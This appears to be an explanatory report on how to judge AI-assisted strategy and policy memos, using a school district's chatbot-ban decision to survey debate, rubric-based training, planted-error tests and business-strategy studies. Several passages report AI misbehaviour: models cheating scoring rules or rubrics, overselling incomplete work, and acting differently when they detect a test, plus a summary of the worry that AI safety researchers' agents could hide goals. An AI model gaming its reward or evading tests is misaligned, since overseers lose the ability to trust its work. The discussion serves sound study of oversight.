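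In debate, a method Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge who knows less. Researchers usually compare it with *consultancy*, in which a single system argues for one answer. In a 2024 experiment by Khan and colleagues, the debaters could quote from a passage that the judge could not read, and judges reached the correct verdict more often with debate than with consultancy. Also in 2024, Kenton and colleagues found that debate had little or no advantage over consultancy on tasks where no information was hidden from the judge.

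Elasky and colleagues tested this harder case with programming problems and logic puzzles. One model proposed a solution and argued for it, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The judge saw the whole problem and the solution. Adding the critic improved the verdicts in three of five pairings of models, by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives correct and incorrect solutions equal weight. In those three, judges became less likely to approve wrong solutions. A single critique gave almost all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

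In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judge also tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a reviewer's objections are of little use to a reader who doesn't check them.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test of debate with human judges. Across five experiments, 507 people chose between a true and a false statement about unfamiliar technology, such as early supersonic aircraft, then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Debate raised individual judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single AI adviser arguing for one side made no significant difference (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Guessing would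 have given 50%, so debate mostly corrected false beliefs without making people good judges. A weighted vote of the judges was 65.3% accurate.

Debate helped AI judges less consistently. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. In panels of similar AI judges, those in the minority switched away from correct answers more often than from wrong ones.

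### Questions without a known answer

Nearly all of these experiments use questions with known answers, because researchers need them to calculate the judges' accuracy. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) deliberately used subjective questions, so it could not measure accuracy. Elasky and colleagues call it a hypothesis that their findings apply to work with less clear-cut answers.

The experiments with a hidden passage resemble the situation of a superintendent who hasn't read the studies. If one AI system defends the memo and another attacks it, the attacker has a strong incentive to bring up the result for the hint-giving tutor. But if two board members have read everything and still disagree, there may be no missing fact for a debate to bring out.

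Supporters of AI reviewers argue that recognising good work is easier than producing it, because a reader only has to compare the memos they are given, while a writer has to search through countless possible ones. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) tested this on short fiction in *Rubric Curriculum RL*. A small model wrote several stories for each prompt and then picked the best by comparing them in pairs. GPT-5.2 rated these picks above the model's ordinary stories, and rated them higher when the model had more stories to choose from. The researchers then trained the model on its own comparisons, adding new criteria as training went on. Human readers preferred the trained model's writing to the original model's 70.5% of the time.

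A sceptic might object that a story's quality is mostly on the page, while the soundness of a strategy depends on things the reader can't see, such as what children will do at home, so a persuasive memo and a sound one may look alike. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (2025) describes an AI system that won 17 of 20 simulated debates against cases written by people. The judge, also an AI system, often praised the quality and density of the debating system's evidence, but the verdicts don't show whether the policies would have worked.

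Motwani and colleagues also found that when they trained a model to write stories against a fixed rubric, the judge's scores rose steadily but the stories did not consistently improve. An adviser who revises a memo until it passes one AI reviewer could get the same result, so the final reader should be a person, or at least a model, whose feedback the adviser hasn't already used.

### Dividing the work on the memo

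The AI reviewer should do the checks whose results a person can verify. It can compare each sentence about a study with the study, redo the sums, and find figures or probabilities that conflict. It can also write the strongest objection to each main claim, with a page number. One round of objections is probably enough, provided someone checks each one against the page cited. Before relying on the review, that person should confirm that the reviewer received the appendix and the exclusion log.

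The principals should decide whether a trial of high school students justifies a ban through grade 8, because AI judges have their weakest record on soundness. They also know things that aren't in the file, such as how teachers responded to the phone rules. The board should make the choice between lost practice and early familiarity. If the superintendent also wants an overall score from the AI reviewer, it can count as one more reader's score, but three models from the same company shouldn't count as three readers.

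### Measuring what a reviewer misses

Planted errors show which of these checks a reviewer can do. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* tested whether four models could find the three ambiguities planted in each of 30 business-case tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro found every piece of missing context and 86% of the ambiguous wording, while DeepSeek's model found 55% of the ambiguous wording.

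The models did worse when the flaw was part of their instructions. One task, about a product meant to relieve a "global loneliness epidemic", defined broad adoption as 100 users in the first month. Three of the four models based their plans on that target, and only Claude objected. Another task was to move half of a firm's bottle customers to tubes while keeping bottle sales at 100%. Two models objected, one noted the problem but tried to comply, and one accepted the order. One case of each kind is too few to rank the models, but the results are a good reason to ask an AI reviewer whether the superintendent's own question contains a mistake, such as assuming that a school filter can block a chatbot on a student's phone.

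For a local test, someone adds 20 errors to an old memo that reviewers have already corrected, and keeps a list of them. The AI reviewer then checks the memo with its usual instructions. Suppose it gets the following results.

| Planted error | Example | Planted | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong figure | Total doesn't equal price times students | 5 | 5 |
| Misdescribed source | Says a high school trial tested sixth-graders | 5 | 4 |
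| Conclusion that goes too far | Blocks every AI tool because of a trial of one | 5 | 3 |
| Missing material | No mention of a serious rival option | 5 | 1 |

The reviewer found 13 of the 20 errors, or 65%, but with so small a sample its true rate could be from about 43% to 82%. The breakdown by type of error is more useful, because it suggests that this reviewer could take over checking the arithmetic while a person would still have to look for missing options. The principals should take the same test, since they may miss even more.

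The result also gives a rough estimate of how many real errors remain. If the reviewer finds 65% of the planted errors and four real ones in the same memo, there were probably about six real errors (4 / 0.65 ≈ 6), so about two remain. This assumes that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones. They are often harder to find, because people tend to plant errors that they can describe in a sentence. To plant a wrong value judgment, someone must also first decide which judgment is right.

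The reviewer should also read a clean copy, because a reviewer that objects to every sentence would find every planted error. If it raises 30 objections to the clean copy and only two are valid, checking them may take longer than reading the memo. The district should repeat the test with new errors whenever it changes the model or the instructions.

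## Judging strategy and policy work produced by AI

So far, a person has written the memo and used AI only for research and review. Suppose the superintendent instead gives the whole question to an AI agent, which returns a finished memo within the hour. The same checks apply, but they may catch less, because developers train AI models partly to win people's approval and because a hundred memos by the same model can share one mistake.

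### Why reviewers may miss more

Bowkis and colleagues, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, set out this worry in detail. They examine a plan to make *superintelligence* (AI far more capable than people) safe by having AI agents do most of the safety research. Each generation of agents would help estimate the probability that the next generation secretly pursues goals of its own. If the estimate was low enough, the developer would deploy that next generation. Bowkis and colleagues argue that these estimates could be badly wrong even if no agent tries to deceive anyone.

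Their argument starts from *hard-to-supervise* tasks, the fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Safety researchers can't test an advanced system where it could do serious harm, so they measure something else, such as its honesty in tests, and judge how much they can infer from it. They also have to combine many uncertain findings into one estimate and decide which lines of research to pursue. This step of the argument applies almost unchanged to policy work, because the school memo's author faces all of these tasks. The board cares about how well children will write in 2032, but the studies measure test scores, so the author has to judge how much can be inferred from those scores and decide what else to look into.

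If people reward a model for answers they approve of, training removes the errors they notice and leaves the ones they don't. Suppose an untrained model makes ten errors per memo. Five are of a kind that reviewers catch 90% of the time, such as wrong totals, and five are of a kind they catch 10% of the time, such as citing a study that doesn't apply to the district. After review, five errors remain. If training has already removed errors in the same proportions, the model makes only five errors per memo, but 4.5 of them are of the kind that reviewers usually miss. Review now catches about 0.9 of the five and leaves 4.1. The final memo is slightly better, but a reviewer who finds almost nothing wrong with it has learned much less about its quality. This problem probably applies to policy work at least as strongly as to safety research, because fewer of a memo's claims are ever tested by experiment.

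AI agents may also make mistakes that people wouldn't. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for hidden goals and names the file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. In policy work, an agent might treat two school districts with the same name as one and produce an otherwise flawless cost estimate for a district that doesn't exist. Someone who has spent years catching colleagues' mistakes might not think to look for that. Ordinary fact-checking would still catch many such errors if the checker opens every source and also checks the parts that people usually get right.

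Copies of a model share the same *weights*, the numbers set during training that determine its answers. They are therefore likely to make more similar errors than different people would, and adding more copies soon stops helping, just as it does with reviewers who think alike. In policy work, the problem can spread beyond one memo. The adviser cites neighbouring districts' bans as evidence, but if those districts all asked the same model, their bans may reflect a single opinion.

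Even correct findings can add up to a wrong conclusion. In Bowkis and colleagues' example, an agent writes ten papers that each suggest its successor is safe, but all ten rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. For the school district, suppose the board starts from even odds that a ban would help. An agent writes ten analyses, each twice as likely to favour the ban if it helps as if it doesn't, and all ten favour it. If they are independent, the odds that the ban helps are 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, which leaves a 0.1% chance that it doesn't. But suppose all ten assume that a test taken soon after practice measures lasting learning. If there is a 20% chance that this is false, and the analyses are then uninformative, the chance that the ban doesn't help is

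0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.5 ≈ 0.10.

That is a hundred times higher, even though each of the ten analyses may be free of mistakes on its own terms. A reader can trace the shared assumptions of a memo with six sources in an afternoon. An AI-written report with 300 sources is much harder to check, and a reader who asks the agent to pick out the most important sources has to trust its judgment.

Two parts of the argument apply less well to policy work. Bowkis and colleagues expect that safety research may come to depend on arguments people can't follow, but a school board is unlikely to adopt a memo it can't follow. They also stress that deploying an unsafe superintelligence could be catastrophic before anyone noticed the error. But a district can start a ban in a few schools and repeal it later, though it may never learn whether the ban worked.

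The case rests more on reasoning than on measurement. Bowkis and colleagues cite AI systems that produced convincing but false mathematical proofs and oversold incomplete work. People caught those errors, so these examples show that models make them but not how many others go unnoticed. That number is hard to measure because such errors are hard to detect, which also makes them dangerous.

### Judging the memo and judging its author

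Carlsmith distinguishes two ways to evaluate AI-written research. *Output-focused* evaluation examines the work itself, with or without AI assistance such as critiques and debate. *Process-focused* evaluation examines the system that produced the work, including how its developers made it. It includes testing the system on many other tasks and studying its internal workings, so it is broader than reading a process record, which covers only how someone wrote one memo. Most real evaluation mixes the two, as when an employer reads a candidate's writing sample and also calls the candidate's previous employers.

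Output-focused evaluation has limits, even with AI help. Carlsmith doubts that AI could help ordinary online workers evaluate new research in string theory well enough. In process-focused evaluation, evaluators study how a system behaves on tasks they can check well, and use this to predict its behaviour on tasks they can't. If an agent has correctly described 500 studies, including many that didn't support its conclusion, that is some reason to trust its description of the next one. Carlsmith thinks such behavioural evidence can be extremely powerful, provided the system isn't deliberately misleading its evaluators.

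Bowkis and colleagues are more doubtful. They distinguish the *true task* from a *training proxy*, a related task that is easier to check. In their example, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, and the proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty tests. A model could master the proxy and still fail at the true task if the existing tests don't measure honesty well. Similarly, a model could learn to predict the results of every completed trial of classroom chatbots. If those trials all measured test scores within a term, the model might not be able to predict how children will write in 2032.

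Models already write well, but this doesn't show that training on an ever wider range of checkable tasks will make them good at uncheckable ones, as some people expect. People can judge ordinary prose fairly reliably, so Bowkis and colleagues think direct training on human feedback better explains why models write well. To validate a proxy for an uncheckable task, researchers need either a theory that predicts how skills transfer or a better way to judge the task itself, and finding a better way to judge it is the original problem.

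The post *AI Safety Isn't So Unique* replies that other fields face the same difficulty. Nobody can train a model by rewarding it for curing Alzheimer's disease, because the result would take too long. Even in ordinary AI development, researchers who see a score go up have to ask whether it was the right score. Much useful research still gets done. The author therefore expects AI companies to work hard on training models for tasks without quick feedback, and hopes that safety research will benefit from what they find.

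Carlsmith takes some comfort from the same point, but warns that solutions may come too late and that mistakes in other fields may do less harm. In policy work, companies will have a commercial incentive to sell good strategic advice, but customers who can't tell good advice from bad will pay for advice they like. The post predicts that training on people's ratings of research would produce work that looks good but isn't useful. One commenter who had built several self-improving systems reported that almost every one ended up cheating its scoring rule, and that making one useful took about a month of corrections.

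### How developers train a model without an answer key

In *reinforcement learning*, a model produces several answers to the same request, something scores them, and training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. For code, the score can come from software tests. For a story or a memo, developers have used people's ratings or a second model trained to imitate those ratings. More recently, they have given an AI judge a rubric and used its scores as the reward.

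Motwani and colleagues trained a model on a fixed rubric, and it earned higher marks without consistently writing better stories. Its stories also became less varied and repeated phrases more often, and a few contained stray words in other languages.

Their alternative, *Rubric Curriculum RL*, changes both the scoring and the rubric. The model writes eight stories for each prompt. A frozen copy of the original model compares them in pairs on one criterion, such as plot, and a story's score is the share of the other seven it beats. After every 100 rounds of training, the researchers add another criterion. The newest criterion counts for half of the reward, and the earlier ones split the other half equally.

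If someone trained a model to write policy memos this way, the fifth criterion might be the treatment of alternatives. It would have a weight of 1/2, and each of the first four would have a weight of 1/8. A draft that beat six of the other seven on alternatives, but only three of seven on each earlier criterion, would receive

1/2 × 6/7 + 4 × 1/8 × 3/7 ≈ 0.64.

The average draft gets 0.5, so training would make drafts like this one more likely. Comparing drafts makes the standard change as the model changes, because a draft has to beat the model's other current drafts. Adding criteria changes the standard again before the model has learned to exploit the old criteria.

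The table compares versions of the method on a model with 4 billion parameters, small by current standards. GPT-5.2 judged the stories. The last two columns give the improvement on a test of health advice, first on all the questions and then on a subset whose marking criteria several medical professionals had approved.

| Training method | Stories preferred to the original model's | Health advice, all questions | Health advice, approved criteria |
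|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric, each answer scored alone | 57.5% | +8.3% | +7.5% |
| Fixed rubric, answers compared | 69.6% | (no figure) | (no figure) |
| Criteria added gradually, each answer scored alone | 55.7% | +13.4% | +23.9% |
| Criteria added gradually, answers compared | 73.9% | +14.6% | +25.4% |

Comparing answers produced most of the gain for stories but contributed little for health advice, where the gain came from adding criteria gradually. Motwani and colleagues suggest that this is because many health criteria are close to yes-or-no questions, such as whether an answer lists every side effect of a treatment, and a judge can score those one answer at a time. A memo has to be judged on both kinds of criteria. "Gives the cost per student" is close to a yes-or-no question, while "assesses serious rivals" is more like judging a story's plot.

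The researchers also trained models on one criterion at a time for 200 rounds. Performance on that criterion kept improving, but the overall quality of the stories peaked at about round 100 and then fell. A model rewarded for stating uncertainty might similarly admit real doubts at first and later attach a probability to every sentence. Buyers therefore have reason to be careful with published rubrics such as the American intelligence standards, because if a developer used the same criteria in training, a high score might mainly show that the training worked.

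People also preferred the trained model's stories in the human comparison described earlier, so the gains were not just an AI judge's opinion. But this is still limited evidence about policy work. Even on stories, one AI judge gave inconsistent results. Claude Opus 4.5 preferred the trained model's stories in 59% of comparisons but gave them a slightly lower average score on a rubric (40.0 out of 100, against 40.8 for the original model). Someone also had to write the criteria by hand. Motwani and colleagues hope to extend the method to long research tasks by judging each stage in turn, from the sources to the final report. They have not yet tested this, though other developers already use rubrics to train research agents.

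### Strong on checkable tasks, weaker on judgment

Training with automatic checks has driven gains in coding and mathematics. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, tracks progress with a *time horizon*, the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's original results showed the time horizon doubling every four months. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and found that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

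The update also included tasks that require judgment, and models remain weaker at these than at coding. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. That was METR's own opinion, and other researchers might have found some of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is the METR task most like judging a memo's reasoning, so the result matters for using AI to review strategy and policy work as well as to write it.

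*Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research group Epoch AI, found faster improvement on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics. It similarly cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. The superintendent therefore can't conclude from a model's ability to prove theorems that it will give good advice on school policy. It would be equally wrong to assume that this year's weaknesses will last, because the models are changing quickly.

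### Experiments on business strategy

Researchers have tested AI on strategic tasks, mostly in business. An early study, *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), used data from a start-up accelerator and a competition and found that models could generate and evaluate strategies about as well as entrepreneurs and investors. But a model whose evaluations match those of investors may also repeat their mistakes.

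Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, avoided that problem by checking predictions against outcomes. They chose 30 technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter and asked models which project in each pair would raise more. The projects launched after the models' training data ended, so the models couldn't have memorised the results. Each model judged every pair in both orders, for a total of 30 × 29 = 870 comparisons. The researchers gave the same information to 346 managers and three investors with MBAs.

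The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, produced a ranking of the projects that had a 0.74 correlation with the money they raised, and it put about 79% of pairs in the right order. The correlations for people's rankings ranged from 0.04 to 0.45. Averaging several models, or combining models with people, did not beat the best single model.

This is good evidence that models can make some business forecasts better than experienced managers. With only 30 projects, though, the 95% interval for the 0.74 runs from about 0.5 to 0.87. It is also the highest of several models' scores, so it would probably be lower on new projects. And the task was to predict what thousands of backers would like within a few weeks, from descriptions written to attract them, which is different from deciding what a company should do over five years. For the school memo, the closest equivalent would be predicting how parents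 will react to the ban, not whether it will help their children.

Allen and McDonald (2026), in *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, tested longer-term choices with a business-school simulation. The player runs a battery company for eight periods and divides its research budget between an established technology, which initially brings in about 80% of revenue, and a new one. Allen and McDonald ran 34 models through the simulation, hiding names the models might recognise, and compared the results with those of 249 MBA students.

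Newer models generally did better until early 2025, when several, including o3-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, beat the students' average. Larger models from later that year, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, fell below it because they earned high profits but invested too little in the new technology. This suggests that models can improve on other tests without improving at strategy, but all of these models have since been replaced, so the result doesn't show how current ones would do.

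The simulation gives exact results, but the ranking also depends on a value judgment about which results count. Allen and McDonald's score combined total profit, total revenue and final revenue from the new technology. A company owner who cared only about profit over the eight periods might have preferred the models that scored poorly.

### When confidence improves more than the work

An AI system can also change how people feel about a strategy without improving it. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2026) reports an experiment in which 976 managers planned a profitable start-up that would cut restaurant food waste by 50% within five years. Each wrote a plan and estimated its chance of success, then revised both. The researchers randomly assigned them to revise alone, with GPT-4o as an ordinary chatbot, or with Aristotle, a structured assistant. Aristotle also used GPT-4o, but passed requests to specialised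 helpers that guided managers to explain why their plan should work. Two experts rated all the plans without knowing which group had written them.

| Change compared with managers who revised alone | Ordinary chatbot | Structured assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Managers' own estimate of success | +1.7 points | +3.3 points |
| Experts' estimate of success | +6.2 points | −0.9 points |
| Experts' rating of quality (1 to 5) | +0.26 | −0.03 |

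The structured assistant made managers more optimistic, but the experts saw no improvement on average, and both of the assistant's negative figures could easily be due to chance. The ordinary chatbot modestly improved the plans. Even managers who revised alone raised their own estimates by about five points, so going over a plan again can make its author more confident.

The effects differed greatly between subgroups. Among the 113 participants with PhDs, the structured assistant raised estimates of success by 8.4 points with no clear gain in quality. Among 184 managers with at least ten years' management experience, it raised quality by 0.42 points, and their confidence also rose. These results come from small subgroups in an exploratory study of a 2024 model and need repeating, but they suggest that an adviser's growing enthusiasm while working with an AI system is poor evidence that the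 memo is improving.

Two newer models also rated the plans. They agreed much more with each other on the chance of success (a κ of 0.64) than with the experts (0.25). Nobody built the start-ups, so the experts' estimates were opinions too. But a buyer who saw only the AI judges' agreement would not know that the experts disagreed with them.

### How much to hand over

Research on business strategy has led to a debate about how much of the work people should delegate to AI. *Can AI Do Strategy?* (2026), the introduction to a special issue of *Strategy Science*, separates how much causal reasoning a task requires from how much freedom an organisation gives the AI system. It describes four levels of reasoning, which the school district's questions illustrate.

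| Level | Kind of question | Example for the district |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What will happen if things continue? | How many students will use chatbots next year under the present policy? |
| 2 | What happens if we take a familiar action? | How much does a filter reduce chatbot use on school devices? |
| 3 | What would happen if we tried something new to us? | Would the district's experience with phone rules carry over to chatbots? |
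| 4 | What new approach would make a goal possible? | Could teachers redesign homework so that chatbots make students write more? |

Organisations can give an AI system progressively more freedom, from summarising information to recommending options, making routine decisions within limits, and setting the organisation's direction. The essay argues that organisations will delegate first where they can measure performance, even if that work doesn't require the deepest reasoning. It names four conditions for delegation: frequent feedback, limited damage from mistakes, a clear objective, and someone who is accountable.

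Adjusting bus routes meets all of them. Delays are apparent the same day, a bad route can be reversed within a week, the aim is clear, and the transport manager is responsible. The chatbot ban meets few of them, because feedback will be late and ambiguous and board members disagree about what matters most. On this view, an AI system could propose options for the ban, but the board should choose.

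Contributors to the issue disagree about whether this limit is temporary. Felipe Csaszar thinks the main question is whether people can make strategy verifiable enough for AI to learn from results. Teppo Felin thinks AI can't do strategy at all, because it recombines past patterns while strategists have to reason about futures that don't yet exist. The Kickstarter forecasts count against a broad version of Felin's view, since the models predicted the success of projects they had never seen. But those forecasts tested prediction, at the first level, and Felin's argument is mainly about inventing new approaches.

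Jessica Hullman and Mari Sako emphasise the human work of framing the problem. If the superintendent asks "Should we ban AI?", an excellent answer may still miss that the real problem is how teachers set homework. James Evans argues that AI should bring out productive disagreement within an organisation instead of giving it a single recommendation. Karim Lakhani wants rigorous trials of AI in real organisations, which would help provide evidence missing from experiments on simulations and invented start-ups.

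Other papers in the issue identify more specific strengths and weaknesses. *Mean Articulation Machines* (McBride, 2026) suggests that models perform better the more a task depends on well-established, widely available knowledge. A model should be better at summarising research on AI tutors than at predicting how this district's teachers will respond to a ban. According to the issue's introduction, Sen, Workiewicz and Puranam found that people often overlook useful analogies but rarely misapply them, while models seldom miss a useful analogy but often suggest false ones. A model might remind the adviser of earlier debates about pocket calculators, but a person should decide whether chatbots resemble calculators. In a study by Kanis and colleagues, using a model led people to consider more factors in less depth, and their forecasts did not improve.

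### Repeating the work with different models

A district can rarely afford to hire five advisers for the same question, but it can easily run an AI system five times. The district should use models from at least three companies and give each the same brief, without the superintendent's opinion, several times in fresh sessions. Every run should return a recommendation, the main assumptions, and a list of what the model considered and dropped.

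If one model recommends a ban in all five of its runs, the answer is repeatable but may still be wrong. Differences between models are more useful because they point to something a person can check.

| Option | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban through grade 8 | Recommended | Recommended | Dropped: main trial tested older students |
| Tutors that withhold answers | Dropped: district has no licence | Not mentioned | Recommended |
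| Change how teachers set homework | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

A vote would favour the ban by two to one, but the reason in Model C's column is correct, and neither Model A nor Model B has addressed it. The superintendent can give them that reason and see whether they still recommend the ban. In the Kickstarter tournament, averaging did not beat the best model, which is another reason not to rely on a vote. But the researchers knew which model was best only after the results came in, and the district won't find out which of its models is best.

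The superintendent would miss the last row by looking only at the models' lists. A person should write a short list of options before reading any of the memos, and then look for options that every model left out. When all the models drop an option for the same reason, it's worth checking whether they relied on the same source. Running the brief again without that source will show how much the recommendation depends on it.

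### Adding questions with known answers

A buyer can also test a system on questions whose answers the buyer knows but the system doesn't. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two kinds of material for research on hard-to-supervise tasks, and both would suit a school district. One is work that an expert can judge easily but a layperson can't. For example, the district's lawyer knows whether state law allows a particular filter, so the lawyer can grade an answer that would convince everyone else. The other is completed research that the system hasn't seen, such as a trial published after the system's training ended.

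The district's own records are especially useful, because the results may never have appeared online. A tester can give the system the file on the phone restrictions, with every document dated after the decision removed, and ask what happened next, such as whether complaints from parents rose or fell and whether teachers enforced the rule. For a published trial, the tester has to turn off web search, or the system could look up the result.

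A good score on a few questions is weak evidence of skill. Someone guessing on 20 yes-or-no questions will get at least 12 right about a quarter of the time, but at least 15 right only 2% of the time. The district should therefore build a bank of questions over several years and keep the answers private. It can mix some of the questions into ordinary briefs, since a system may behave differently when it detects a test.

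The district can also use the bank to test whether skill on easy questions carries over to harder ones. Suppose it tries five models on simple questions about costs and enrolment, and then on questions about how teachers and parents responded to past policies. If the same models do best on both sets, that is modest evidence that performance on checkable questions is related to judgment. If the rankings are unrelated, the district should stop treating correct sums as a reason to trust a model's advice about people.

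Suppose a model correctly answers 19 of 20 questions about costs but only 11 of 20 about how teachers and parents will respond. The superintendent could still use it to check the budget and draft a list of options. Asking the teachers would be a better start for checking the claim that 80% of them will enforce the ban.
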